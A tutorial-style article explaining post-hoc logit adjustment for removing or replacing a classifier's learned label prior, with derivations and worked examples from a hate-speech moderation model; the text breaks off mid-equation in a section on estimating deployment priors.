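# Removing a learned label prior from a trained classifier by post-hoc logit adjustment

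## How a classifier learns how common each label is

Post-hoc logit adjustment changes the predictions of a trained classifier without training it again. A classifier is a program that assigns a label from a fixed list to an input, such as a photograph or a message. Most classifiers learn to do this from examples that people have labelled, and in most collections of examples some labels are far more common than others. The classifier learns these frequencies too, which biases its predictions towards the common labels. Post-hoc logit adjustment removes this bias by subtracting from each label's score an amount that depends on how common the label was in training. The correction takes very little computation. Whether it is a good idea depends on where the frequencies came from and what the predictions are for.

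A model that moderates posts on a social network might label each one benign, offensive (insults and obscenities) or hateful (attacks on people for traits such as race, religion or sex). Most posts are benign and very few are hateful.

### From raw scores to the posterior

For each post, the model computes three raw scores, called logits, one per label. They can be positive or negative and need not add up to a particular total. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, then dividing each result by the sum of all three. If a post gets logits of 0.12 for benign, 0.69 for offensive and 0 for hateful, the powers are about 1.13, 1.99 and 1, and the probabilities are about 27%, 48% and 24%. The model outputs the label with the highest probability, here "offensive". Adding the same number to all three logits would not change the probabilities,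 because softmax depends only on the differences between the logits.

The meaning of these probabilities depends on how the model was trained. During training, the model processes a post whose correct label is known and receives a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave that label. A probability of 48% on the correct label gives a penalty of about 0.73, and a probability of 24% gives about 1.43. This penalty is called the cross-entropy loss, and training gradually changes the model's internal numbers to reduce its average.

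Now take all the training posts that look exactly alike to the model, and write x for that shared input. Let q(y) be the share of them that carry label y, and f(y) the probability the model gives that label. The average penalty on these posts is

−Σ q(y) log f(y), summed over the labels.

The model can output any values f(y) that add up to 1. *Machine Learning* (Duarte, Seljak and Terao, 2025), a review chapter for particle physicists, handles this constraint with a Lagrange multiplier and finds that the average penalty is lowest when the ratio q(y)/f(y) is the same for every label. Since the q(y) and the f(y) both sum to 1, that ratio must be 1, so f(y) = q(y). If 24 in 100 of these posts are hateful, predicting a 24% chance that a post is hateful gives a lower average penalty than any other prediction.

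That share is the posterior, p(y|x), which is the probability of each label given the input. *Neural Network Classifiers Estimate Bayesian a posteriori Probabilities* (Richard and Lippmann, 1991) gives simple proofs of this result for cross-entropy and for squared error, an older penalty. The result holds at the minimum of the loss, which a real network with limited data only approaches. The posterior is also specific to the training data.

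### The prior inside the posterior

Bayes' rule takes the posterior apart:

p(y|x) = p(x|y) · p(y) / p(x).

The factor p(y) is the label prior, the probability of each label before the input is seen. In a training set, it is the share of examples with that label. The factor p(x|y) is the class-conditional distribution, which describes how inputs are distributed among the examples of one label. For example, it describes what hateful posts look like, regardless of how many there are. The divisor p(x) is the overall frequency of the input, which is the same for all three labels and so cannot affect their order.

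The rule can be worked out by counting, as a made-up example shows. Suppose the training set holds 100,000 posts, and a certain wording occurs in 1 of every 1,000 benign posts, 20 of every 1,000 offensive posts and 40 of every 1,000 hateful posts.

| Label | Training prior | Posts in the set | Posts with the wording | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 90% | 90,000 | 90 | 27% |
| Offensive | 8% | 8,000 | 160 | 48% |
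| Hateful | 2% | 2,000 | 80 | 24% |

The wording is twice as typical of hateful posts as of offensive ones, but offensive posts are four times as numerous, so "offensive" is still twice as probable as "hateful". If the three labels were equally common, the same wording would give "hateful" a probability of 66%. Logits are on a log scale, so multiplying by the prior p(y) becomes adding log p(y) to each label's score. Post-hoc logit adjustment subtracts this term.

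Networks learn the prior from the training examples, and there is good evidence that they learn it before anything else. Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, tracked the outputs of networks from the first steps of training. The outputs first moved towards the average of the target labels, which is the same for every input, and only later did the networks begin to tell inputs apart. They call this average the "optimal constant solution" because it is the best output available to a model that ignores its input. For the moderation model, it would be 90%, 8% and 2% for every post. This follows from the cross-entropy argument above if we treat the entire training set as a single pile of identical posts.

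Rubruck and colleagues proved that this early phase must occur in deep linear networks, a simplified kind that mathematicians can solve exactly, if the data have a certain symmetry and the network has bias terms (constants it adds regardless of the input). Their evidence for ordinary image-recognition networks is experimental. They also found the effect in networks without bias terms, where features common to all inputs had the same effect as bias terms, and in human volunteers who learned a category task over three days. They cite earlier work by Kang and colleagues in which trained networks reverted to the constant solution on inputs unlike their training data. If the same holds for text, a post in slang absent from the moderation model's training data would get a score that reflects little besides the label frequencies.

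### When the prior is worth keeping

A prior is useful when it matches the data the classifier will run on. If 2% of the posts on the platform are hateful, and the other frequencies match too, then 24% is the correct probability for the post in the table. A moderator who removed every post with that wording as hateful would be wrong about three times in four.

A learned prior that doesn't match the test data can lower accuracy. In *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker trained small neural networks on artificial data with two equally common classes, then tested them on sets with various proportions. When one class made up only 10% of the test set, accuracy was 90.1% without adjustment and 94.0% after the researchers adjusted the outputs using the true class frequencies. When the test set was split evenly, like the training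 set, accuracy was 87.0% with or without the adjustment.

### How a prior comes to be unwanted

Sometimes the people who collect the data choose the label frequencies themselves. Saerens and colleagues give the example of a case-control study, in which medical researchers recruit half their subjects from people with a disease and half from people without it. A model trained on the result starts from even odds of illness, which don't match any actual population. The design is popular because it is cheap. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, wrote for political scientists who study war. Their data listed every pair of countries in every year since the Second World War, and 1,042 of the 303,814 entries, or 0.34%, were at war. They showed that a researcher could keep all the wars and a small random sample of the peaceful pairs, save up to 99% of the variable cost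 of collecting data, and lose little precision, as long as they corrected for the sampling afterward. Without that correction, the probabilities are badly off. For example, if a warning sign is ten times as frequent among pairs at war as among pairs at peace, a model trained on equal numbers of each would put the chance of war at 91% when the sign appears, while in the full data it is about 3%.

Particle physicists do much the same when they train a classifier to separate signal from background events. Duarte and colleagues call a training set with equal numbers of each a common choice, although the signal may be very rare in the real experiment. The signal may also come from a hypothetical particle that does not exist, in which case its true prior is zero.

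Hate speech researchers seldom sample by label, since they do not know the labels in advance, but their methods of finding posts still distort the label frequencies. Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, collected tweets that contained terms from a hate speech lexicon and had crowdworkers label them. Of 24,802 tweets, 5% were labelled hateful, 76% offensive and 16.6% neither. Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HateDay*, instead drew 240,000 tweets at random from a single day in September 2022, had annotators apply the same three-way scheme, and found that hateful tweets averaged 0.7%. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) reports 14.12% hateful posts in its own dataset, and warns that labelling only tweets with strong hate words can inflate the figure. Filtering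 by keyword also changes what the posts of each label look like, which no correction for label frequencies can undo. For example, many of the harmless tweets in the dataset from Davidson and colleagues were included because they contained lexicon entries such as "charlie" or "bird".

Even a training set that mirrors one population faithfully can be wrong for the next. Tonneau and colleagues put the share of hateful tweets at 1.7% in India and 0.2% in Kenya, so a model that had learned the Indian frequencies would carry a prior for hate some eight times too high into Kenya. (The Kenyan figure rests on 31 hateful tweets, so the ratio is rough.)

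A user may want to remove even an accurate prior, because the rare labels matter as much as the common ones. In the made-up training set, a model that called every post benign would be wrong only 10% of the time, but it would never detect an offensive or hateful post. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2021), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, therefore judge classifiers by the balanced error, which is the average of the error rates of the individual labels. The all-benign model has an error rate of 0% on benign posts and 100% on both offensive and hateful posts, so its balanced error is 67%. Minimising this error means picking the label under which the post is most likely, however rare the label, and for the wording in the table that label is "hateful".

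The classifier that Davidson and colleagues trained made the kind of error at issue here. Its overall precision was 0.91 and its recall was 0.90, but it misclassified almost 40% of the hateful tweets, mostly by giving them a milder label. It is hard to say how much of this error came from the scarcity of hateful examples, because the experiment did not isolate that cause and some of the missed tweets contained no slur or curse word for the model to detect.

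Someone can turn a general-purpose language model into a moderation classifier by asking it whether a post is hateful and comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next word. This requires no labelled moderation data, but the model often favours one answer from the start. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, asked 29 models yes-or-no reasoning questions and found that most leaned towards one answer regardless of the question's logic, some towards "Yes" and others towards "No". *RBCorr* (2026) reports a moderate lean towards "No" on yes-or-no datasets in all the models it covers, though answers were usually more evenly spread in larger and instruction-tuned versions. Such a lean carries no information about the posts on any platform, so there is little reason to keep it.

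### A short history of the correction

The idea is much older than the networks people now apply it to. In logistic regression, the simplest model of this family, the prior affects only one constant, the intercept, and King and Zeng's "prior correction" shifts that constant according to the share of events in the sample and in the population. They did not present it as new. Epidemiologists usually credit Prentice and Pyke in 1979, and econometricians credit Manski and Lerman in 1977, who credited an unpublished comment by Daniel McFadden. Richard and Lippmann pointed out in 1991 that if a neural network's outputs are read as posteriors, they can be corrected for a difference in label frequencies between training and test data. Machine learning researchers working on imbalanced data approached the problem through the threshold, the probability above which a two-label classifier predicts "yes".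 Provost warned in 2000 that using standard classifiers on such data without moving the threshold "may well be a critical mistake". In 2002 Saerens and colleagues called the general formula well known and added a way to estimate the new label frequencies from unlabelled data when they are unknown. The recent interest dates from Menon and colleagues, who applied the correction to deep networks with many labels, most of them rare, at a time when others were rescaling the weights of the network's last layer or redesigning the loss. They acknowledged that the plain correction was standard. Their version multiplies the log prior by an adjustable strength, τ, before subtracting it, because the probabilities that neural networks produce are often miscalibrated, meaning they do not match how often the labels turn out to be right.

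## Deriving the correction from Bayes' rule

The derivation compares the training data, in which some labels are common and others rare, with an imaginary population that contains the same kinds of benign, offensive and hateful posts but equal numbers of each. A trained classifier estimates the posterior for the training data, and Bayes' rule converts this into the posterior for the imaginary population, called the balanced posterior.

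### Dividing one population by the other

Write π(y) for the training prior of label y, and L for the number of labels, which is three in the moderation example. In the training data, Bayes' rule gives

p(y|x) = p(x|y) · π(y) / p(x).

In the balanced population, every label has a prior of 1/L. The class-conditional distribution p(x|y) stays the same by assumption. The overall frequency of the input does change, since a wording typical of hateful posts turns up more often when a third of all posts are hateful. With p_bal(x) for the new frequency, the rule becomes

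p_bal(y|x) = p(x|y) · (1/L) / p_bal(x).

Dividing the balanced equation by the training equation removes p(x|y), which a classifier never computes on its own:

p_bal(y|x) / p(y|x) = [1 / π(y)] · [p(x) / (L · p_bal(x))].

The last bracket contains two more unknown quantities, but for a given post it has the same value whatever the label. That value follows from the fact that the balanced posteriors of a post must add up to 1, so there is no need to know p(x) or p_bal(x):

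p_bal(y|x) = [p(y|x) / π(y)] / Σ [p(y′|x) / π(y′)], summed over all labels y′.

The correction divides each probability by the label's training prior, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. The usual shorthand is p_bal(y|x) ∝ p(y|x)/π(y), where ∝ means "proportional to".

Saerens and colleagues reach a more general formula by the same route. They write p(x|y) once in terms of the training data and once in terms of the new data, then set the two expressions equal. The resulting formula multiplies each posterior by the ratio of its new prior to its old one, and equal new priors are a special case. Elkan (2001) proved the two-label version in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. He noted that solving for the actual values of p(x|y) involves more unknowns than equations, but that the ratio between the two labels' values is enough.

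Davis (2020), in *Posterior Adaptation With New Priors*, showed that this holds for any number of labels. He treated the values of p(x|y) as unknowns in a system of linear equations and proved that the system has exactly one positive solution up to a common scale factor, which cancels in Bayes' rule. Davis computed the solution as an eigenvector of a matrix, but it is easier to divide each posterior by its prior. Substitution shows that these ratios also satisfy his equations.

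The ratio p(y|x)/π(y) is the factor by which the input has raised or lowered the probability of the label. If 2% of posts are hateful and the model gives a post a 15% probability of being hateful, the ratio is 7.5. By Bayes' rule, the ratio equals p(x|y)/p(x), so it measures how likely the input is among posts with that label relative to all posts.

### From probabilities to logits

Softmax makes each probability proportional to *e* raised to the power of the logit. A logit is therefore the logarithm of the probability plus some constant, which can differ from post to post but not from label to label. Dividing by π(y) becomes subtracting its logarithm:

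adjusted logit of y = logit of y − log π(y).

This is post-hoc logit adjustment at a correction strength of 1. Applying softmax to the adjusted logits gives the balanced posterior if the original outputs were the true posterior for the training data.

Adding the same constant to every label's logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies every power of *e*, and their sum, by the same factor. The adjusted logit therefore omits the terms with L, p(x) and p_bal(x), which are the same for every label. For the same reason, someone who has only the number of training examples per label can subtract the logarithm of that number instead of the log prior, since the two differ by the logarithm of the total number of examples.

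The logarithm has to be natural because softmax uses powers of *e*. Using base 10 would subtract only 43% of the intended amount. The formula fails for a label with no training examples. Its log prior is minus infinity, so subtracting it would make the classifier predict that label for every input.

In most networks, the correction can be built into the last layer's bias terms. That layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of features plus the label's bias term, so subtracting log π(y) from the bias term is the same as subtracting it from the logit. For the moderation model with priors of 90%, 8% and 2%, the bias terms rise by 0.105 for benign, 2.526 for offensive and 3.912 for hateful, and the model runs exactly as fast as before. If the layer has no bias terms, Menon and colleagues point out that a feature with a constant value can supply them. If a company offers access only to the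 model's output probabilities, a user can divide those by the priors and get the same result.

The correction changes only the bias terms, so the features that the network computes from a post stay the same. *Generalised Balanced Softmax* (2026) describes this as changing the decision boundary while leaving the learned representation alone. *Beyond Logit Adjustment* (2026) treats the correction as a special case of giving each label a fixed offset of any size. That paper is about systems with very many labels, which first shortlist the highest-scoring labels and then reorder the shortlist. Reordering cannot recover a correct label that is not on the shortlist, so accuracy cannot exceed the share of examples whose correct label is on it. Rare labels are the most likely to be left off, which is a reason to subtract the log prior before making the shortlist.

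A simple model trained on rebalanced data differs from the original in little more than its bias terms. In *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification*, Guéneau, Celisse and Delange (2026) trained a logistic regression on simulated data with a loss that gave the rare and the common label equal total weight. Its probabilities were close to those of the ordinary model with only the intercept changed. They also proved that rebalancing changes only the intercept of the true posterior if the inputs for each label are normally distributed with the same covariance. A deep network can differ in more than its bias terms, because training it on different data can also change its features.

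### The moderation example, worked both ways

For an example post, the moderation model outputs 60% benign, 25% offensive and 15% hateful, which correspond to logits of 1.387, 0.511 and 0. The table shows the correction calculated first by dividing probabilities and then by subtracting from logits.

| | Benign | Offensive | Hateful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training prior | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| **Using probabilities** | | | |
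| Model's output | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Output divided by prior | 0.667 | 3.125 | 7.500 |
| Rescaled to sum to 1 | 0.059 | 0.277 | 0.664 |
| **Using logits** | | | |
| Model's logit | 1.387 | 0.511 | 0 |
| Log prior | −0.105 | −2.526 | −3.912 |
| Adjusted logit | 1.492 | 3.037 | 3.912 |
| After softmax | 0.059 | 0.277 | 0.664 |

Before the correction, the post was four times as likely to be benign as hateful. In the balanced population, it is about eleven times as likely to be hateful as benign, because the correction multiplies every post's odds of hateful against benign by 0.90/0.02, or 45.

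A factor of 45 can overturn quite confident predictions. Suppose the model gives another post 95% for benign, 2% for offensive and 3% for hateful. Dividing by the priors gives 1.06, 0.25 and 1.5, so the corrected label is "hateful", with a balanced posterior of 53%. On a platform with the training frequencies, 97 out of 100 such posts would not be hateful. Both probabilities are correct, but the 53% applies to a population in which the three labels are equally common, while the 3% applies to the posts people on that platform actually write.

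### Why the largest adjusted logit minimises the balanced error

If the model's outputs are the true posterior, choosing the label with the largest adjusted logit gives the lowest possible balanced error.

Let h be a classifier, and h(x) the label it assigns to input x. Its accuracy on label y is the share of that label's examples to which it assigns y. To compute it, add up p(x|y) over all the inputs that h labels as y. (For continuous inputs, an integral replaces the sum.) The balanced error is 1 minus the average of these accuracies. Each input gets exactly one label, so it contributes to the accuracy of exactly one label, and the whole expression becomes

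balanced error = 1 − (1/L) Σ p(x|h(x)), summed over all inputs x.

The label chosen for one input does not affect the terms for the others, so the sum is largest, and the error smallest, when h picks the label with the largest p(x|y) for each x. Bayes' rule gives p(x|y) = p(x) · p(y|x)/π(y). Since p(x) is the same for all labels, this label also has the largest p(y|x)/π(y), and therefore the largest adjusted logit.

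The wording from the made-up training set illustrates the sum. It occurs in 0.1% of benign posts, 2% of offensive posts and 4% of hateful posts. Calling every post with this wording hateful adds 4 percentage points to accuracy on hateful posts, which adds 1.33 points to the average over the three labels. Calling them offensive would add 0.67 points, and calling them benign would add 0.03. Ordinary accuracy weights every post equally, so the best choice under that measure is "offensive", the most common label among posts with this wording.

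Collell, Prelec and Patil (2018), in *A simple plug-in bagging ensemble based on threshold-moving*, proved the same theorem in terms of macro-accuracy, which is 1 minus the balanced error. Their proof also covers classifiers that choose between labels at random. Choosing randomly between two labels gives a weighted average of their ratios of probability to prior, which can never exceed the larger ratio. In their example, a model gives the common label a probability of 0.7 and the rare label 0.3, with priors of 0.8 and 0.2. The ratios are 0.875 and 1.5, so the rule chooses the rare label.

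The theorem is stated for test data with the same label proportions as the training data, but the proof above does not need that condition. Menon and colleagues observe that the optimal classifier does not change with the label priors if the class-conditional distributions are fixed. The correction must still use the label frequencies the model was trained on, because its outputs reflect those frequencies.

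#### Fisher consistency

A method is Fisher consistent for an error measure if it reaches the lowest possible value of that measure when it has unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit them. Post-hoc logit adjustment is Fisher consistent for the balanced error because, under these conditions, minimising the cross-entropy loss yields the true posterior, and subtracting the log prior then yields the optimal label. This property does not guarantee a good result from a particular network trained on limited data.

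Weight normalisation, a rival method for rare labels, lacks this property. It divides each logit by a number that is meant to be smaller for rare labels, such as the label prior, whereas logit adjustment subtracts. For the post from the table, dividing the logits of 1.387, 0.511 and 0 by the priors gives 1.54, 6.39 and 0, so the label is "offensive". Adding 1 to all three logits leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, but dividing then gives 2.65, 18.9 and 50, and the label becomes "hateful". Subtraction gives "hateful" in both cases. Menon and colleagues add that if a rare label has a negative logit and some other label a positive one, division cannot rank the rare label first.

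One experiment compared logit adjustment with weight normalisation on artificial data with two labels, one of which made up 5% of the examples. Each label's inputs formed a round cloud of points, so the best possible dividing line was known in advance. At a suitable strength, logit adjustment came close to that line's balanced error, while weight normalisation made the results worse at every setting tried. The data fit the theory, so the experiment shows little about photographs or posts.

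Menon and colleagues also built the log prior into the training loss, as an alternative to subtracting it after training. A network trained this way estimates the balanced posterior directly. Menon and colleagues warn against using both methods on the same model, because the second correction would distort probabilities that are already balanced.

The posterior is only an estimate, and Collell and colleagues stress that the performance of their method depends entirely on how good that estimate is. They tested the rule on 36 data sets with two labels, using bagging, which averages the predictions of many classifiers trained on random resamples of the data. For each data set, they also searched for the threshold that gave the best macro-accuracy on the test data. Compared with this best threshold, the rule based on the prior lost an average of 1.9 percentage points with decision trees, and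 1.7 points on the 26 data sets where they used neural networks. These are small gaps for a threshold that requires no tuning, though the data sets were mostly small tables of measurements, not text or images.

### With two labels, the correction only moves the threshold

Suppose the moderation model has just two labels, hateful and not hateful. Let π be the share of hateful posts in the training data and p the probability the model gives "hateful". The corrected label is "hateful" when

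p/π > (1 − p)/(1 − π).

Multiplying both sides by π(1 − π) gives p − pπ > π − pπ, which simplifies to p > π. The correction is therefore equivalent to flagging a post when its probability exceeds the training prevalence. If 2% of the training posts are hateful, the threshold falls from 50% to 2%.

The correction subtracts log(π/(1 − π)) from every post's log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). This number is the same for every post, so the ranking of posts doesn't change. Guéneau and colleagues point out that every threshold on the original probabilities therefore has a matching threshold on the corrected ones that flags exactly the same posts, with the same true and false positives.

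The correction therefore leaves the ROC curve unchanged. This curve plots the share of hateful posts that a model catches against the share of other posts that it wrongly flags, at every possible threshold. The correction only picks a different point on the curve, and the area under the curve, a common summary of how well a model ranks examples, stays the same. This follows from arithmetic alone, so it holds however well the model was trained. In the two-label case, a team that already chooses its threshold on labelled validation data gains only a sensible starting point from the correction.

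Guéneau and colleagues also tested whether the training frequencies affect ranking when a new model is trained for each one. They trained logistic regressions on simulated data in which the rare label made up from 3% to 50% of the examples. They measured how many rare examples each model caught while keeping false alarms below a set share of everything it flagged. The results were almost identical across training frequencies. They conclude that rebalancing label proportions alone cannot improve a classifier on this measure, and that new training examples help only if they change what the data for each label look like.

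An experiment by Davis shows the trade-off in moving the threshold. He drew single numbers from two bell curves centred on −1 and 1 and used the exact posteriors. With equal priors, the best threshold is 0. When one label makes up 80% of the data, the threshold that minimises overall error moves to 0.69, towards the centre of the rarer label's curve. Davis was adapting a balanced classifier to unbalanced data, but his counts, read in reverse, show the effect of removing an 80/20 prior.

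| | Boundary at 0.69 (prior kept) | Boundary at 0 (prior removed) |
|---|---|---|
| Error on the common label | 4.5% | 15.9% |
| Error on the rare label | 37.8% | 16.0% |
| Overall error | 11.2% | 15.9% |
| Balanced error | 21.2% | 15.9% |

Removing the prior cuts the error rate on the rare label by more than half but more than triples it on the common label. The balanced error falls by 5 percentage points, while the overall error rises by almost 5.

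Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (Alsulaimawi, 2026) gives the optimal rule for two labels in terms of the likelihood ratio, which here is p(x|hateful) divided by p(x|ordinary) and does not depend on the priors. A post should be flagged when this ratio exceeds how bad a false alarm is relative to a miss, multiplied by the number of ordinary posts per hateful post, which is 49 at a prevalence of 2%. Minimising the balanced error means flagging a post whenever the ratio exceeds 1, so at that prevalence it is the right policy if missing a hateful post is 49 times as bad as a false alarm.

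The number 49 comes from the label frequencies, and probably nobody chose it on purpose. At a prevalence of 1% it would be 99. It can still make sense to act on an improbable label. Elkan's example is a bank that refuses a large credit card payment that is most likely legitimate, because approving a fraudulent one would cost much more. He recommends training on the data as they are, then making decisions from the probabilities and the actual costs. When those costs are known, they are a better guide to the threshold than the label prior.

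The result also depends on how the labels are divided up. If the benign and offensive labels are merged into one, the post from the worked example has a 15% chance of being hateful and an 85% chance of not being, with priors of 2% and 98%. The corrected probability of "hateful" is then 90%, compared with 66% when there were three labels. Hateful posts now make up half of the imaginary population instead of a third.

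### With three or more labels, the ranking of examples can change

Moderators often sort posts by the probability of one label to review the worst first. The correction keeps this order when there are two labels, but may change it when there are three or more.

Suppose that 9.0% of the training posts are offensive, 0.9% hateful and 90.1% benign. Dividing the model's probabilities by these priors is the same, up to a constant factor, as multiplying them by 1, 10 and 0.1. The model splits most of its probability about evenly between "offensive" and "hateful" for post A, and between "offensive" and "benign" for post B.

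| | Offensive | Hateful | Benign | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A, model's output | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |
| Post A, multiplied by weights | 0.50 | 5.00 | 0 | 5.50 |
| Post A, corrected | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0 | 1 |
| Post B, model's output | 0.40 | 0 | 0.60 | 1 |
| Post B, multiplied by weights | 0.40 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.46 |
| Post B, corrected | 0.87 | 0 | 0.13 | 1 |

Before the correction, post A ranks above post B for "offensive", with 50% against 40%. Afterwards it is far below, with 9% against 87%. (Softmax never outputs exactly zero, but very small numbers in place of the zeros give practically the same result.)

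The reversal comes from the rescaling step. The weight for "offensive" is 1 for both posts, but rescaling divides by a sum of 5.50 for post A and 0.46 for post B, because post A's remaining probability went to a rare label and post B's went to a common one. With only two labels, the remaining probability always belongs to the same label, so the sum depends only on p and the order stays the same.

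With more than two labels, the correction still multiplies the ratio of any two labels' probabilities by the same factor on every post. Sorting posts by the ratio of the probability of "offensive" to that of "benign" therefore gives the same order before and after the correction. The order can change when posts are sorted by the probability of one label against all the others combined, and this can change the ROC curve for that label against the rest.

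Which ranking is better depends on the mix of posts. If the model's outputs are exact, the original probabilities give the best ROC curve for separating offensive posts from the others when hateful and benign posts occur in the same proportions as in the training data. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, under which ranking by likelihood ratio catches the most true cases at any given rate of false alarms. The corrected probabilities give the best ranking when the other posts are half hateful and half benign. A moderation team whose queue resembles the training data should therefore sort it by the uncorrected probability of "offensive", even if it uses the adjusted logits to label posts.

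## Removing a label distribution versus replacing it

Subtracting the log prior from a classifier's logits replaces the learned prior with a uniform one, which gives each of the L labels probability 1/L. The 1/L term can be omitted because it shifts every logit by the same amount, but using the adjusted logits still means assuming that all labels are equally common. For a social network, that assumption is usually much worse than a prior of 90%, 8% and 2%.

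### The formula for any target prior

The general formula of Saerens and colleagues works for any target prior. Write ρ(y) for the deployment prior, the share of each label in the data the classifier will run on. In terms of logits, the formula is

new logit of y = logit of y − log π(y) + log ρ(y).

Subtracting log π(y) from the logits removes the training label frequencies, and adding log ρ(y) puts in the deployment frequencies. A uniform ρ gives plain post-hoc logit adjustment. When ρ equals π, the two terms cancel and the model's outputs don't change. A team that makes no correction is therefore assuming that the deployment prior equals the training prior.

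Suppose the moderation model is used on a new platform where 97% of posts are benign, 2% offensive and 1% hateful. The model originally gave the post from the worked example 60%, 25% and 15%. On the new platform, the results for that post are as follows.

| | Benign | Offensive | Hateful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's logit | 1.387 | 0.511 | 0 |
| After subtracting the log training prior | 1.492 | 3.037 | 3.912 |
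| After adding the log deployment prior | 1.462 | −0.875 | −0.693 |
| After softmax | 0.825 | 0.080 | 0.096 |

The classifier gave this post a 66% probability of being hateful under the uniform prior. With the platform's label frequencies as the prior, it labels the post benign again, and more confidently than before any correction, because both harmful labels are rarer on the platform than in the training data. "Hateful" is also now more probable than "offensive", because the share of offensive posts fell to a quarter of its training value and the share of hateful posts fell only to half.

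*Order-Aware Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) compares the training prior with a uniform one on image streams, using a model trained on an imbalanced version of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs with ten labels. The training prior did better when the stream's labels had become roughly balanced, and the uniform prior did better when the stream kept the training imbalance. The formula predicts this if the method divides out the chosen prior, because dividing by the training frequencies prepares a model for balanced data, while dividing by equal frequencies leaves its predictions unchanged.

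### Equal treatment of labels or the fewest mistakes

Choosing ρ amounts to choosing what counts as a good classifier. Wei, Narasimhan and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers Under Prior Shifts*, make this precise with a standard lemma. Take a loss such as cross-entropy, average it separately over the examples of each label, and combine the averages using a weight g(y) for each label. The outputs that minimise the combined loss are proportional to

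[g(y)/π(y)] · p(y|x),

which is the target-prior formula with g in the place of ρ. The same goes for error rates. Equal weights give the balanced error. Weights equal to the deployment frequencies give the overall share of mistakes at deployment, since a label that makes up 97% of the posts then accounts for 97% of the score. No single prior is right for both aims unless the labels really are equally common.

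The two aims can lead to very different decisions about the example post. Among 1,000 such posts on the new platform, about 825 are benign, 80 offensive and 96 hateful. Calling them all benign produces about 175 mistakes, and calling them all hateful produces about 904. But the first policy misses all 96 hateful posts, and a team that applies it to every borderline post may catch very little hate. A platform that deletes posts automatically has good reason to minimise total mistakes, while counting labels equally makes sense for a researcher who wants to know whether a model can recognise hate at all.

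### A prior can stand in for costs

People who choose a uniform prior for deployment often do so because they think errors on rare labels are worse. Elkan expresses such judgements directly as costs, then predicts the label with the lowest expected cost under the model's probabilities.

Let c(y) be the loss from misclassifying an example of label y, whichever wrong label it receives. The expected loss of predicting label j is then the sum of c(y) · p(y|x) over all labels except j, which is smallest when the omitted term, c(j) · p(j|x), is largest. If c(y) is 1/π(y), the inverse of the label's training frequency, minimizing the expected loss means picking the label with the largest p(y|x)/π(y), which is post-hoc logit adjustment.

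In the moderation example, these costs are 1.11 for a benign post, 12.5 for an offensive one and 50 for a hateful one. For the post with probabilities of 60%, 25% and 15%, predicting "benign" has an expected cost of 10.6, "offensive" 8.2 and "hateful" 3.8. The decision with the lowest expected cost is therefore "hateful", the same as after subtracting the log prior.

Both methods lead to the same decisions. A team that applies misclassification costs keeps the original 15% probability of "hateful" and can report it to a reviewer or a court. Subtracting the log prior replaces that probability with 66%, the value under balanced classes.

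Changing the training set is another way to reach the same decisions. For two labels, Elkan proved a theorem for how many negative examples to keep so that a classifier with the usual 50% threshold makes cost-sensitive decisions. If correct decisions have zero cost, the theorem multiplies the number of negatives by the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. When 2% of posts are hateful and the cost of an error on each label is inversely proportional to that label's frequency, this ratio is 1/49, and keeping one ordinary post in 49 leaves equal numbers of both labels. Elkan doubts that such rebalancing has much effect on the standard Bayesian and decision tree methods of his day.

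Costs can express more than a prior can. With two labels, Elkan shows that the optimal decisions depend on a single number computed from the cost table, so every reasonable set of costs corresponds to some prior. With three labels this no longer holds, because the cost may depend on which wrong label the classifier picks. For example, labeling a benign post hateful and deleting it is worse than labeling it offensive and hiding it behind a warning, but a prior has only one number per label, so it cannot represent this difference.

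Costs can also vary from case to case. In Elkan's example of card payments, refusing a fraudulent payment gains the bank $20, refusing a legitimate one loses it $20, approving a legitimate one earns 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses the whole amount. The bank should therefore refuse a $1,000 payment when the chance of fraud exceeds about 4%, but a $50 payment only when it exceeds about 23%, and no fixed prior gives both thresholds.

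When deployment frequencies and costs both matter, the adjustment adds log ρ(y) for the frequencies and log c(y) for the costs. A team can count the same concern twice if it installs a uniform prior because missing hate speech is serious, and then adds an extra penalty for missing it. The two penalties multiply, probably without the team intending it.

### Estimating the deployment prior without labels

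The formula requires ρ, but the labels at deployment are usually unknown. The most direct way to estimate ρ is to label a random sample of the new data, which is expensive when labels are rare. If 0.2% of posts are hateful, a sample of 1,000 will contain about two of them. Unlabelled posts cost almost nothing, so the classifier's outputs on them may be a cheaper way to estimate the new frequencies.

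A toy model has two labels, positive and negative, and one yes/no feature, which is present in 80% of positives and 20% of negatives. After training on equal numbers of each label, it gives a case with the feature an 80% chance of being positive and a case without it a 20% chance. Training on balanced data is reasonable when the eventual label frequencies are unknown, as Elkan notes, because the outputs can be adjusted for the real prior later.

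Suppose the true prevalence at deployment is 10%. The feature then appears in 26% of cases, with 8 percentage points coming from positives (80% of 10%) and 18 from negatives (20% of 90%). Counting the cases the model labels positive therefore gives an estimate of 26%, which is far too high. Averaging the model's probabilities gives a worse estimate, 35.6%, because each probability still reflects the 50% training prior.

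#### The confusion-matrix method

The errors behind the 26% are predictable, so it is possible to undo them. The model labels 80% of positives and 20% of negatives as positive. If these rates stay the same at deployment, then

0.26 = 0.8 · ρ + 0.2 · (1 − ρ),

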